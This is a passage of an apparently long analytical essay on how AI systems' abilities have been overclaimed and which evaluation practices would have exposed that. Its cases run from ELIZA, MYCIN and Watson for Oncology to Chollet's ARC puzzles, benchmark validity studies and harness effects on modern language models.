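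In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy for each. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. They also corrected their estimates about half as fast as they should have under probability theory. Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would start afresh with each task, but that seems too strict, because someone who doesn't know how an assistant works has some reason to expect skill at one task to carry over to another.

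Human difficulty is also a more misleading guide to some models than to others. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that the recent model gemma-4-12b struggled with much the same kinds of everyday reasoning problem as people did, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories. Someone who used human difficulty to predict that model's results on these problems would have done quite well.

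### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and rearranged the words to fit a template. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA could find the pattern "you … me" and reply "What makes you think I hate you". It had no information about hatred or the user. Yet Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges.

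ELIZA had no test score, but its conversation alone may have led people to credit it with broad ability, because until then everyone who could hold a conversation had also had the rest of a human mind. The story about the secretary is weak evidence for this, though, because she may have wanted privacy for what she was typing without believing that the program understood it. Weizenbaum took such reactions seriously. According to *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he came to oppose replacing people with computers in roles that involve "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love".

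### Misleading names for program parts

Researchers could also mislead themselves. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that they gave parts of their programs "wishful mnemonics", names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL that assumed what the programs were supposed to show. He suggested that a researcher call a program's main loop "G0034" instead and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it did some part of understanding.

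If we rename the General Problem Solver's "goal" G0034, we can still explain what the program does. It keeps comparing the current formula with G0034, which is a description of the formula to be reached. "Goal" was therefore a fairly harmless name. The word "read" is more misleading in an IBM executive's claim, quoted by Mitchell, that Watson could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". If we replace "read" with "search an index of", the claim no longer suggests that Watson could apply those texts to a patient.

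But a plain description can also make a real ability sound trivial, as McDermott later argued in his defence of Deep Blue. Renaming a program's parts is therefore a good way to check whether a claim has any support beyond the name, but it cannot show that the claim is false.

### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that an early success is progress toward the whole goal. *A History of First Step Fallacies*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012), compares it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky if you keep climbing. Admirers of Deep Blue called it the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems".

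Mitchell (2021) lists four fallacies, and the first is the assumption behind such remarks, that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also reject a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, and expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others.

Dreyfus was right that an early success does not guarantee a later one. But it doesn't follow that there was "no reason to think that we are making progress towards AI", as he also wrote. Some early steps do lead to later successes. Developers now train language models with backpropagation, a method of adjusting the connections in a neural network to reduce its errors. Brooks says that it took thirty years to get from backpropagation to deep learning, and that many researchers were sure the method had no future.

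It helps to ask which parts of an early system a later one could reuse. Deep Blue's 8,000 chess patterns were useless outside chess, while backpropagation contained nothing specific to any task. A researcher in the 1980s could have seen that difference, but could not have predicted from it how successful backpropagation would become.

Mitchell's list of fallacies includes misleading names and the belief that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily play checkers like an adult than see and move like a one-year-old. The ChatGPT maths results also support Mitchell on this point. But her examples of what is hard for machines included carrying on a conversation, which language models now do well, so such a list can go out of date quickly.

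The last item on the list is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body. Whether it needs one is an open question, and calling the assumption a fallacy presumes the answer. Mitchell still thinks bodies matter, though she grants in her 2026 essay that text contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. She also mentions that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. At least some of what people regard as intelligence evidently doesn't require a body.

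### Who gains from a broad claim

Some people benefit when others draw these conclusions. Mitchell notes that a large improvement on a benchmark can get a paper accepted, and that companies usually announce new models with the benchmarks on which they beat their competitors. Brooks blames university and company press offices in particular. A program may have made progress on only one instance of learning, but that qualification soon gets lost and the headline describes progress on learning in general.

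Investors may be receptive to such headlines. In *Where's the AI*, the AI researcher Roger Schank described a belief common among venture capitalists that someone might discover the secret of intelligence in a garage and drop it into a machine. Anyone who believes this has reason to treat an impressive demonstration as a sign that somebody has found that secret.

One product's success can lead buyers to expect as much from others with the same brand. Buyers who can't inspect software have to rely on the maker's reputation. This is often sensible, since a company that makes good washing machines will probably make good dryers. But the Watson that advised on cancer worked very differently from the one that won the quiz, and the shared name made this hard for buyers to see.

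Bad news reaches buyers more slowly than good news, partly because the seller often holds the test results and complaints and has little reason to publish them. IBM's slides about unsafe cancer recommendations were a year old when reporters obtained them. IBM was promoting the 90% agreement figure from India by December 2016, but the full paper that allowed Coiera to find the flaw appeared only in 2018. A hospital that has paid for a product may not want to publicize its mistake either.

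Corrections can be slow even when the evidence is public, because someone still has to check it. Samuel published the moves of his checkers program's famous win, but the win kept its reputation for decades before Schaeffer checked the moves with a stronger program.

### The opposite error

People also often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This can be reasonable. Suppose that we give a chess program a 10% chance of having broad ability. We think a program with broad ability would have a 90% chance of beating the world champion, and a narrow one only 1%. If the program wins, the probability that it has broad ability rises to

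(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

Then we learn that a narrow program with a fast enough search would have a 60% chance of winning. The same victory now supports a probability of only

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

The numbers are invented, but they show how someone could sincerely treat chess as a test of general intelligence in 1958 and reject it by 1997 because they had learned more about how a machine could win.

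Deciding that a task needs no intelligence because a machine did it is a mistake if we haven't found out how the machine did it. If a machine's success were enough to prove that a task needs no intelligence, no result could ever count as evidence of machine intelligence. Dismissing tasks one at a time is also a mistake. Any one task is weak evidence of generality, but a single system that does many of them is much stronger evidence, which a critic who judges each task separately will miss.

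Others assume that a new system will fail because older ones did. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played table tennis against people. Dreyfus was right to doubt much of the optimism of the 1960s, but a critic who is right on one question may not be a good judge of the next.

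Past failures are good evidence about a new system if it shares their causes. Unlike expert systems, for example, language models don't need people to write down every fact, though they may have other limitations. KOAA's *Researcher Rodney Brooks says current AI intelligence is overrated* reports that Brooks found these models "a little surprising" but warns against mistaking their performance for competence. The warning is fair, but it needs checking against each new model, especially since forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI.

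The habit of judging machines as if they were people can also make them look worse than they are. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice on raising children. These answers were all equally useless, but some were odder. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is at least on the right subject, while advice on baby food is bizarre. Among parents who saw the odder mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the less odd ones. A person who gave such odd answers would probably be no use on other questions either, but parents rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful.

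## Which tests would have exposed the overclaims earlier?

MYCIN did well in a blinded comparison with specialists, and many later AI systems were never tested this way. But every patient in the test had meningitis, so even stricter judges would not have discovered that MYCIN would have given a cholera patient an antibiotic and no fluids.

A blinded comparison can test a claim about skill, such as that a program does about as well as certain people on one kind of case. Testing a claim about scope, meaning which kinds of case the program can handle, requires other kinds of case. Even for skill, ten cases support only a modest claim. MYCIN missed no treatable organism in its ten cases, but a program that missed a treatable organism in 25% of such cases would still have a 6% chance of the same result (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). To rule out a 1% rate of dangerous mistakes with similar confidence, testers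 would need about 300 cases with no such mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### What MYCIN's builders recommended

MYCIN's builders knew that their comparison was only part of an evaluation. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, they set out nine steps for taking an expert system from an idea to a product:

1. Design the system, and state its long-term goals and how to measure success.
2. Build a prototype that handles a few cases, to show that the approach is feasible.
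3. Run informal test cases and improve the system with feedback from experts and users.
4. Formally test the quality of its decisions.
5. Formally test whether the intended users find it acceptable.
6. Run it for an extended period in one real setting.
7. Study whether it is useful on a large scale.
8. Adapt the program for wide distribution.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance.

The blinded comparison belonged to step 4. According to the builders, many systems never got past step 3, only a few had reached step 4, and essentially none had been formally tested with users. Anyone who took MYCIN's score as a sign that computers were ready to practise medicine was skipping five steps. IBM later skipped some of these steps by selling Watson for Oncology without a clinical trial. The product reached step 9 before anyone had compared patients' results with and without it.

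The order of the steps also helps explain a failure. If a program gives good advice in step 4 but doctors reject it in step 5, the cause is probably something other than the advice, such as an awkward keyboard or a consultation that takes too long.

Testers also need a standard for the right answer. MYCIN's builders counted its advice as correct if it agreed with experts who had the same information, even if both turned out to be wrong. They decided against judging it by the bacteria that the laboratory eventually found or by whether the patient recovered. Recommending drugs against the four likeliest bacteria is still reasonable if the laboratory then finds a fifth, so rare that no specialist expected it. Patients also sometimes die after the best available treatment, or recover after the wrong one.

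IBM's concordance studies used much the same standard, so agreement with doctors was a reasonable thing to measure. But MYCIN's builders also gave human prescribers the same test. Without a similar figure for people, the 93% agreement on breast cancer at Manipal is hard to interpret. If a second tumour board had reviewed the same patients without seeing the first board's decisions, how often its decisions agreed with the first board's would have shown whether 93% was high or low.

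Comparing a program with humans also keeps the target realistic. MYCIN's builders learned from such a comparison that their original goal of 90% approval was unrealistic. In *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, Chandrasekaran (1983) warned against the "superhuman human" fallacy of holding a program to a standard that no real doctor meets.

The builders also recommended keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after every change to the program. New rules could interfere unexpectedly with old ones, so a correction for one patient might spoil the advice for another. Rerunning the cases takes little effort and catches many new faults. But the team has already adjusted the program to suit those cases, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence that it will advise well on new patients.

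The main burden of the MYCIN tests was the time they took from experts. In the second test, some reviewers took more than a year to return their forms, although the team had paid them a small fee. For the meningitis test, the team asked fewer questions and supplied a checklist, which cut the time by more than half. Letsinger, the student who reanalysed the results, also looked for contradictions in the 800 ratings. In 15 cases, reviewers had rejected a prescription identical to their own, and in 22 they had rated identical treatments for the same patient differently. Some seem to have reacted to the doses, which they had been told to ignore. A check like this takes very little work and gives some idea of how far to trust the judges.

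Chandrasekaran also recommended examining a program's intermediate conclusions as well as its final diagnosis, because the structure of its reasoning might help predict whether it would cope with a larger field. For example, INTERNIST-I's most common fault was attributing a finding to the wrong cause, but counting its correct diagnoses did not show this. The fault would probably have caused more trouble as the number of diseases grew.

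Ten years later, O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) surveyed a whole literature on the subject in *Expert system verification and validation*. They distinguished verification ("building the system right") from validation ("building the right system"). Software could do some of the verification by finding rules that contradicted each other, formed loops or led to no conclusion. But these checks could not establish that the knowledge was complete. If no rule mentions a disease, testers can discover the omission only by using cases from outside the knowledge base.

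Eighteen years before Watson played *Jeopardy!*, O'Keefe and O'Leary stressed that a model may be valid for one application and not for another. They also warned that a poorly validated system with a beautiful interface could be dangerous, because the interface might lead users to trust the system's advice more than they should.

### Choosing the cases

INTERNIST-I's builders kept only the 19 cases out of 42 that the program had the knowledge to solve. Testers could instead take every patient who arrives at a clinic between two dates, then report the share of cases the program covers, its score on those cases, and its score on all cases with the rest counted as failures. This takes little more work than the original test, since the team has to look at the excluded cases anyway. For INTERNIST-I, counting all 23 excluded cases as failures would have lowered the share of correct diagnoses from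 58% to about 26% (0.58 × 19/42), assuming they had about as many diagnoses per case as the other 19. The estimate rises to 41 to 44% if the program is credited with the diagnoses it could probably have made in the excluded cases.

Most unselected patients are ordinary cases, and a hundred routine infections might not distinguish a specialist from a student. That was a good reason to test MYCIN on ten difficult cases. But a score on difficult cases cannot show how often a program will help in a normal week, so a thorough test needs both difficult and unselected cases.

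External validation means testing a system at sites and on cases that its developers did not use to build it. Critics of MYCIN's first test wanted the program tested outside Stanford, because doctors elsewhere had different prescribing habits and the bacteria there responded differently to drugs. Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen ran a similar test of Watson for Oncology and decided against it after only 31 virtual patients. IBM could have run small trials like this in several countries before it began selling the system. They would have taken some doctors' time, but would have shown early that agreement in one country poorly predicted agreement in another.

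Testing whether a system recognises its limits takes deliberate effort, because builders naturally collect the cases it is meant for. Testers can mix in cases from neighbouring fields, which for MYCIN might have included cholera and a feverish patient with no infection. They should record how often the program declines these cases, and also how often it declines cases it could have handled, because a program that declined everything would get a perfect score on the first measure. McCarthy found MYCIN's problem with just one imaginary patient. The builders had not claimed that MYCIN could treat cholera, but the result would have been useful to anyone inclined to generalise from its score on meningitis.

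People who want to beat a system are often better than its builders at thinking of unusual cases. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that played a restricted version of the video game *Dota 2*, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies that beat it reliably.

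A public challenge is inexpensive, but it exposes overclaims only if the challengers try to win by any means, which the professionals who practised with KataGo were not doing. The equivalent for a medical program would be to pay doctors to look for patients to whom it gives dangerous advice. Finding one such patient would refute a claim that the advice is always safe, though it would not show how often the advice is dangerous.

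### Finding out where the score comes from

A high score means more if a much simpler method scores low. Suppose a hospital's doctors choose one treatment for 50% of patients with a certain cancer, another for 25% and another for 12%. A program that lists all three for every patient, without reading any records, will "agree" with the doctors 87% of the time. These numbers are invented, but most studies of Watson for Oncology scored it in much the same way, counting agreement whenever the doctors' choice was anywhere on its green or orange lists. A hospital could have calculated this baseline from its own records in an afternoon.

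A suitable baseline for MYCIN would have been to prescribe the same broad combination of drugs to every patient. This might have scored fairly well, since the patients' own doctors scored close to MYCIN partly by prescribing more drugs. MYCIN's advantage would then have been avoiding unnecessary drugs, which the reviewers' acceptability ratings did not measure directly.

Testers can also change part of a system and measure how the score changes. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes a mild version of this test, in which Clancey and a colleague, Cooper, varied MYCIN's certainty factors over a wide range. Its advice on the meningitis cases hardly changed, so the content of the rules evidently mattered more than the exact numbers. A stronger test removes a component entirely, or replaces it with a crude one if the system cannot run without it. Deep Blue's team could have replaced the machine's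 8,000 chess patterns with a simple count of the pieces and measured how much worse it played.

Lenat could have tested his program AM by running the same heuristics on concepts written in a language less suited to mathematics than Lisp. That could have shown how much of AM's success was due to Lisp. But he recognised Lisp's role only later, so it would be unfair to blame him for not trying this in 1976.

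Chollet mentions an easier case, a 1960s program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Its author, Evans, had worked out how to solve such puzzles himself and written his method as a program. Exposing the program's dependence on his method would have required puzzles of a type he had not studied, because the method would also have worked on new puzzles of the same type.

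Results are also hard to interpret if the system keeps changing. IBM said it had issued 11 releases of Watson for Oncology in a year, so a two-year trial at that rate would span 22. Testers can freeze one version for the length of the trial, name it in their report, and then rerun a library of old cases on later versions to look for large changes. Freezing a version delays improvements for the patients in the trial, which is a serious drawback if that version has a known fault.

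The doctors' answers need freezing too. Fixing the tumour board's decisions in advance would have prevented the one-sided re-review at Manipal.

IBM tested transfer when it moved Watson from *Jeopardy!* to TREC, the older question-answering test, and it could have done the same for cancer care. It could have given the quiz system some treatment questions before adapting it, then kept a simple log of everything people added, including the doctors' hours, the imaginary patients and the coded facts about each real patient. The log would have shown buyers that specialists in New York had supplied the recommendations, and that the quiz win was poor evidence of their quality.

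### Whether patients do better

The most direct way to find out whether a medical program helps patients is to randomly assign them to doctors with or without it and compare the results. Tupasela and Di Nucci also suggest long-term follow-up and population-based studies. They point out that the Nordic countries keep cancer registries for their whole populations, which researchers can link to treatment records. Using existing records is cheaper than running a trial. But if doctors depart from the program's advice mainly for their sickest patients, the patients who received the recommended treatment will do better even if the advice doesn't help.

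Norden, the IBM health executive, defended selling Watson without a randomized trial, and it is true that a trial could have been enormous. With the usual settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of patients needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the survival rates in the two groups. Suppose Watson would change the treatment of one patient in ten, and that the change would raise those patients' survival from 60% to 80%. If survival is 70% for everyone else, overall survival rises only from 69% to 71%. The trial would need about 8,200 patients in each group.

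Researchers could follow up fewer patients by running Watson on everyone but randomizing only those for whom its advice differs from the doctors' choice. They would then need to detect a difference between 60% and 80%, which takes about 79 patients in each group. They would have to run about 1,600 patients through Watson to find those 158.

Assuming an improvement of 20 percentage points is generous, and a trial would need more than four times as many patients to detect an improvement of 10 points. Doctors could not ethically include anyone for whom either treatment was clearly dangerous, and they would still have to wait for the results. Even so, Manipal's board initially disagreed with Watson about roughly 170 breast cancer patients, which was enough for a small trial, and Watson could have changed treatment only in those cases.

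### How much of this is hindsight?

The table matches each practice with a claim it could have tested.

| Practice | Claim it would have tested | Realistic at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected cases, with coverage reported | INTERNIST-I could diagnose across internal medicine | Yes; its builders had already counted the cases they left out |
| External validation | Watson for Oncology suited hospitals worldwide | Yes, before the product went on sale |
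| Trials that measure patient outcomes | Watson for Oncology improved care | Yes, but slow and expensive |
| Cases outside the intended scope | MYCIN's score showed wider medical competence | Yes, within days |
| Simple baseline | High agreement required a system like Watson | Yes, from existing records |
| Removing or replacing hand-built parts | AM deserved all the credit for its concepts | Mostly hindsight; Lisp's part became clear later |
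| Opponents looking for weaknesses | Samuel's program was unbeatable at checkers | Yes; eight games against two masters were enough |
| Opponents looking for weaknesses | Superhuman Go programs had no simple weak spots | Partly hindsight; the successful search used modern machine learning |
| Frozen versions and frozen decisions | Watson kept up with the science | Yes |
| Transfer test with human work recorded | The quiz win showed that Watson was ready for medicine | Yes; IBM had already run one on TREC |

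The builders already had the technology to run most of these tests. But the right test is easier to choose after learning how a system fails, and a team in 1979 could not have tested its program on every neighbouring disease. A research group with a prototype also had no reason to fund a trial of patient outcomes. The case for demanding one is much stronger once a company sells the program to hospitals.

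Better tests would not have stopped every overclaim. INTERNIST-I's builders published the number of cases they had excluded, but people could still quote the score without mentioning the exclusions. A seller may also prefer not to know what a rigorous study would find, as Norden's private warning about such a study of Watson suggests.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet argues that a high score on a known task doesn't show that a system can learn new ones, because developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge about it or supplying enough training data. For example, a program could store millions of game positions with a good move for each, and handle a new position by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could play a video game superbly but would have only a trace of ability to handle anything new. Chollet therefore defines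 intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much it has practised.

His formula uses the idea that a program's length measures how much information it contains. Take the shortest program that does a task well enough, and call it the solution. The formula then compares three quantities with the solution's length:

- Priors (*P*): how much of the solution the system contains before it starts to practise.
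- Experience (*E*): how much relevant information the system receives during practice that is new to it. If it fails to absorb something, the same information counts again the next time.
- Generalisation difficulty (*G*): how much of the solution is still missing if we have only the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly in practice.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. Two points are given, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that numbers above zero are true. The rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because it keeps information that the simplest rule discards.

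Leaving out some averaging and weighting, each task contributes

skill × *G* / (*P* + *E*)

Suppose two systems reach the same skill, 0.9, at a task whose solution is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with 800 of those bits because its builders have studied the task, and it gets the other 200 from practice. System B starts with 100 bits and gets 900 from practice. The simplest program that fits the practice, combined with what each system started with, still lacks 100 bits of the solution for A and 500 for B.

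| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Contribution | 0.9 × 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.45 |

An ordinary test would rate the systems as equal, but by Chollet's measure B does five times better because it started with much less of the answer. If B learned slowly and needed five times as much experience, its contribution would fall to 0.9 × 0.5 / 4.6, or about 0.10, almost the same as A's. A system can therefore do badly on this measure either because people built in the answer, as with Deep Blue, or because it needed a huge amount of practice, as with OpenAI Five.

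Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task. Chollet hoped for workable approximations, and accepted that it would usually be impractical to measure a system's prior knowledge in full. He advises comparing two systems that have similar priors and can learn the same tasks, setting a level of skill that both can reach, and seeing which gets there with less experience. The test tasks should be new to the developers as well as to the system. Pell had proposed much the same thing in 1992, with tournaments of games that programmers had never seen.

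It is also debatable whether efficient learning is the same as intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it. Chollet did not present his definition as the only correct one. It depends on which tasks we choose and how much we value each, so people with different priorities could rank the same systems differently.

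How efficiently a system learns may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use it. A hospital wants good advice and has little reason to care whether the program learned from a hundred cases or a hundred million. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. To some extent, the same applies to judging generality. Needing a vast amount of text to learn from would not make a system narrow if it did well on many kinds of task that its builders never prepared for.

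Chollet put his ideas into a set of 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker has three attempts to draw the missing grid for a new example. Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on knowledge people have from birth or soon after, such as basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes. He kept 200 of the puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

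François Chollet suggested that a program as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called this "highly speculative" and compared it to the hope in the 1970s that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities. He also listed several weaknesses of ARC, including that nobody had yet established whether success on it predicted success at anything else.

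### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

That weakness concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades because they cannot observe traits such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well AI researchers deal with it. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models.

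The reviewers broke each benchmark down into the ability it was supposed to measure, the task it used and the way it scored answers. For example, the GSM8K benchmark is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to answer school maths problems, and an answer counts if it exactly matches the correct one. The reviewers could then ask whether each benchmark's task and scoring were good stand-ins for the ability.

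Nearly half of the papers offered no evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Although 78% defined what they were measuring, about half of those definitions were of disputed concepts. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete tasks from real work, and only 32% of the papers compared the results with a human baseline. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. MYCIN's builders had included human prescribers and a test of statistical significance in their 1979 evaluation.

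About 27% of the benchmarks drew at least some of their questions from whatever was readily available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a good score does not show how well a model would do with harder numbers. A random sample from a clearly defined range of problems would be better evidence and might need fewer questions.

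These figures describe what researchers reported, so a sound benchmark could count as poorly supported if its authors did not explain it. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements, and when two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even if the percentages are somewhat off, gaps as large as the one in statistical testing are unlikely to disappear.

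*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) tries to estimate abilities from many benchmarks at once. One established method, borrowed from research on human intelligence, looks for hidden factors that explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. But larger language models tend to do better on almost everything. If they beat smaller ones at both logic puzzles and history questions, the method will find a common factor that may be little more than model size.

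Another method predicts scores from trends in model size but doesn't account for errors in the benchmarks. Kearns combined the two approaches in a model where size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined model removed the factor that seemed to stand for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than the size-trend method.

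This could make a claim like "good at mathematical reasoning" easier to check, because an ability estimated from some tests ought to predict results on others. Kearns hopes that using many benchmarks will also average out the faults of each. Averaging works for faults that differ between benchmarks, such as wrong answer keys, but not for faults they share. For example, ten more tests on meningitis would have given a better estimate of MYCIN's skill with meningitis, but they would not have shown how it handled cholera.

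### Reporting standards for medical AI

Medical researchers have addressed part of the problem with checklists of what a published study must report. CONSORT-AI, which an international group published in 2020, covers randomized trials of AI systems. Researchers who follow it report which version of the system they used, which patients and data they excluded, who entered the data and how much expertise that took, how the system's output affected decisions, and the results of any error analysis. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the earlier stage when a few doctors first use a system with real patients. This stage is close to steps 5 and 6 of the MYCIN plan.

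Several items on these checklists cover information missing from the studies of Watson for Oncology, many of which omitted version numbers. A hospital with a completed checklist could have seen these gaps before buying the system. But a reporting standard applies only to studies that someone chooses to run, and CONSORT-AI would not have required IBM to run a trial.

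## Do these lessons apply to today's general-purpose models?

The builders of MYCIN, Deep Blue and Watson for Oncology knew what job each system would do. Developers train a large language model on a huge range of text, and often images and code, without knowing most of the tasks people will give it. A good answer about meningitis is therefore no longer a reason to suspect that the system can do nothing else. But people still prepare models for particular tasks, and testers still choose the cases, so a high score can mislead in some of the same ways it did with the earlier systems.

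### Paying experts for tasks and grading rules

Language models get most of their knowledge from text, but their developers also rely on experts, as the builders of expert systems did, and hire them in large numbers. TechCrunch's *Mercor quintuples valuation to $10B with $350M Series C* (2025) reported that Mercor, which recruits professionals to help train AI, was paying them more than $1.5 million a day.

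Much of this work consists of writing tasks and rules for grading the answers. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that 262 physicians helped OpenAI build. It has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 grading criteria, such as whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance. Another model checks which criteria each answer meets. Developers can also use this kind of rule in training. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

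Paying experts to write training tasks is partly a return to knowledge engineering. If a developer pays a thousand tax lawyers to write tasks, the model's score on tax law will partly reflect their work, and it will be a poor guide to the model's performance in fields where no experts were paid. But training changes a model's weights, so practice on one set of tasks can also improve its work on others. In contrast, MYCIN's rule about steroids could only apply to patients with meningitis, and R1 needed new rules for each new kind of order. Outsiders can't easily measure how much a model's training on some tasks improves its work on others, because developers seldom publish the tasks they have bought.

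### What a harness adds

People also build harnesses, meaning the software, tools and instructions around a model that let it do a task. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the video game *Pokémon Blue* using a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent engineer. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes how the harness read facts about the game from the computer's memory and passed them to the model as text, so the model did not have to rely on the picture. Gemini could also call on copies of itself with special instructions for planning long routes and solving boulder-pushing puzzles.

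Nobody gave Gemini the winning moves, so it deserves much of the credit. But the boulder instructions were written by hand and would be useless in most other games. Finishing *Pokémon Blue* this way is weak evidence that the model could finish an unfamiliar game without Zhang's help.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, allows a cleaner comparison because testers ran the same model with and without a harness. Knoop (2025) reported in *ARC Prize 2025 Results and Analysis* that Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 31% of the puzzles at $0.81 each. With a harness from the company Poetiq, which has the model propose a solution, check it and try again, it solved 54% at about $31 each. Since using the harness cost 38 times as much, some of the gain probably came from extra attempts.

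The advantage was short-lived. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro also scored 54%, without Poetiq's harness, and the following February an updated version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85%. The harness did account for the earlier model's score, but newer models could do as well or better without it.

Training on similar puzzles can also raise a model's score, even without a harness. Knoop noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned the colours of the grids in its reasoning, although the testers had given it only numbers and had not told it that the puzzles came from ARC. It matched the colours to the numbers correctly, so its training data very likely included puzzles of this type. This doesn't show that it had seen the answers to the test puzzles, but it already knew the format, and Chollet had designed ARC to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

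### From exam questions to patients

INTERNIST-I's users had to translate a patient's findings into the program's vocabulary. Chatbots accept ordinary language, but their users still have to decide what to mention and what to do with the answer.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. Some participants could consult one of three language models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. Participants who consulted those models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the group without them.

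Participants often left out important details and did not always adopt a model's correct suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But medical exam questions include all the details at the start, so a higher exam score would not show whether this problem had gone away.

Exams also tend to score only part of a doctor's reasoning. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues. Models were accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor needs that list early to decide which tests to order.

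Rao and colleagues combined accuracy in five areas of reasoning into one score, the area of a polygon. If we plot the five accuracies on evenly spaced spokes and join the points, the polygon's share of the largest possible area is

(*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₅ + *r*₅*r*₁) / 5

A model with an accuracy of 0.9 in four areas and 0.5 in the other gets a combined score of 0.67. A model with 0.82 in all five areas has the same average accuracy and also gets 0.67. The combined score therefore hardly distinguishes an even performer from one with a serious gap, so the five separate scores are more useful.

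### The comparison with the 1980s boom

Senator compares the enthusiasm for language models with the boom in expert systems. He treats the models as another way of capturing knowledge, this time from internet text. That text covers far more than any knowledge base did, but nobody has checked it all for accuracy. What a model has learned is also much harder to inspect than MYCIN's rules, because it is spread over a huge number of weights.

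The current boom is much larger than the one in expert systems. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, compared with roughly $3 billion, in 2024 prices, for expert systems in 1985. Senator counted papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in their titles at the main American AI conference and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

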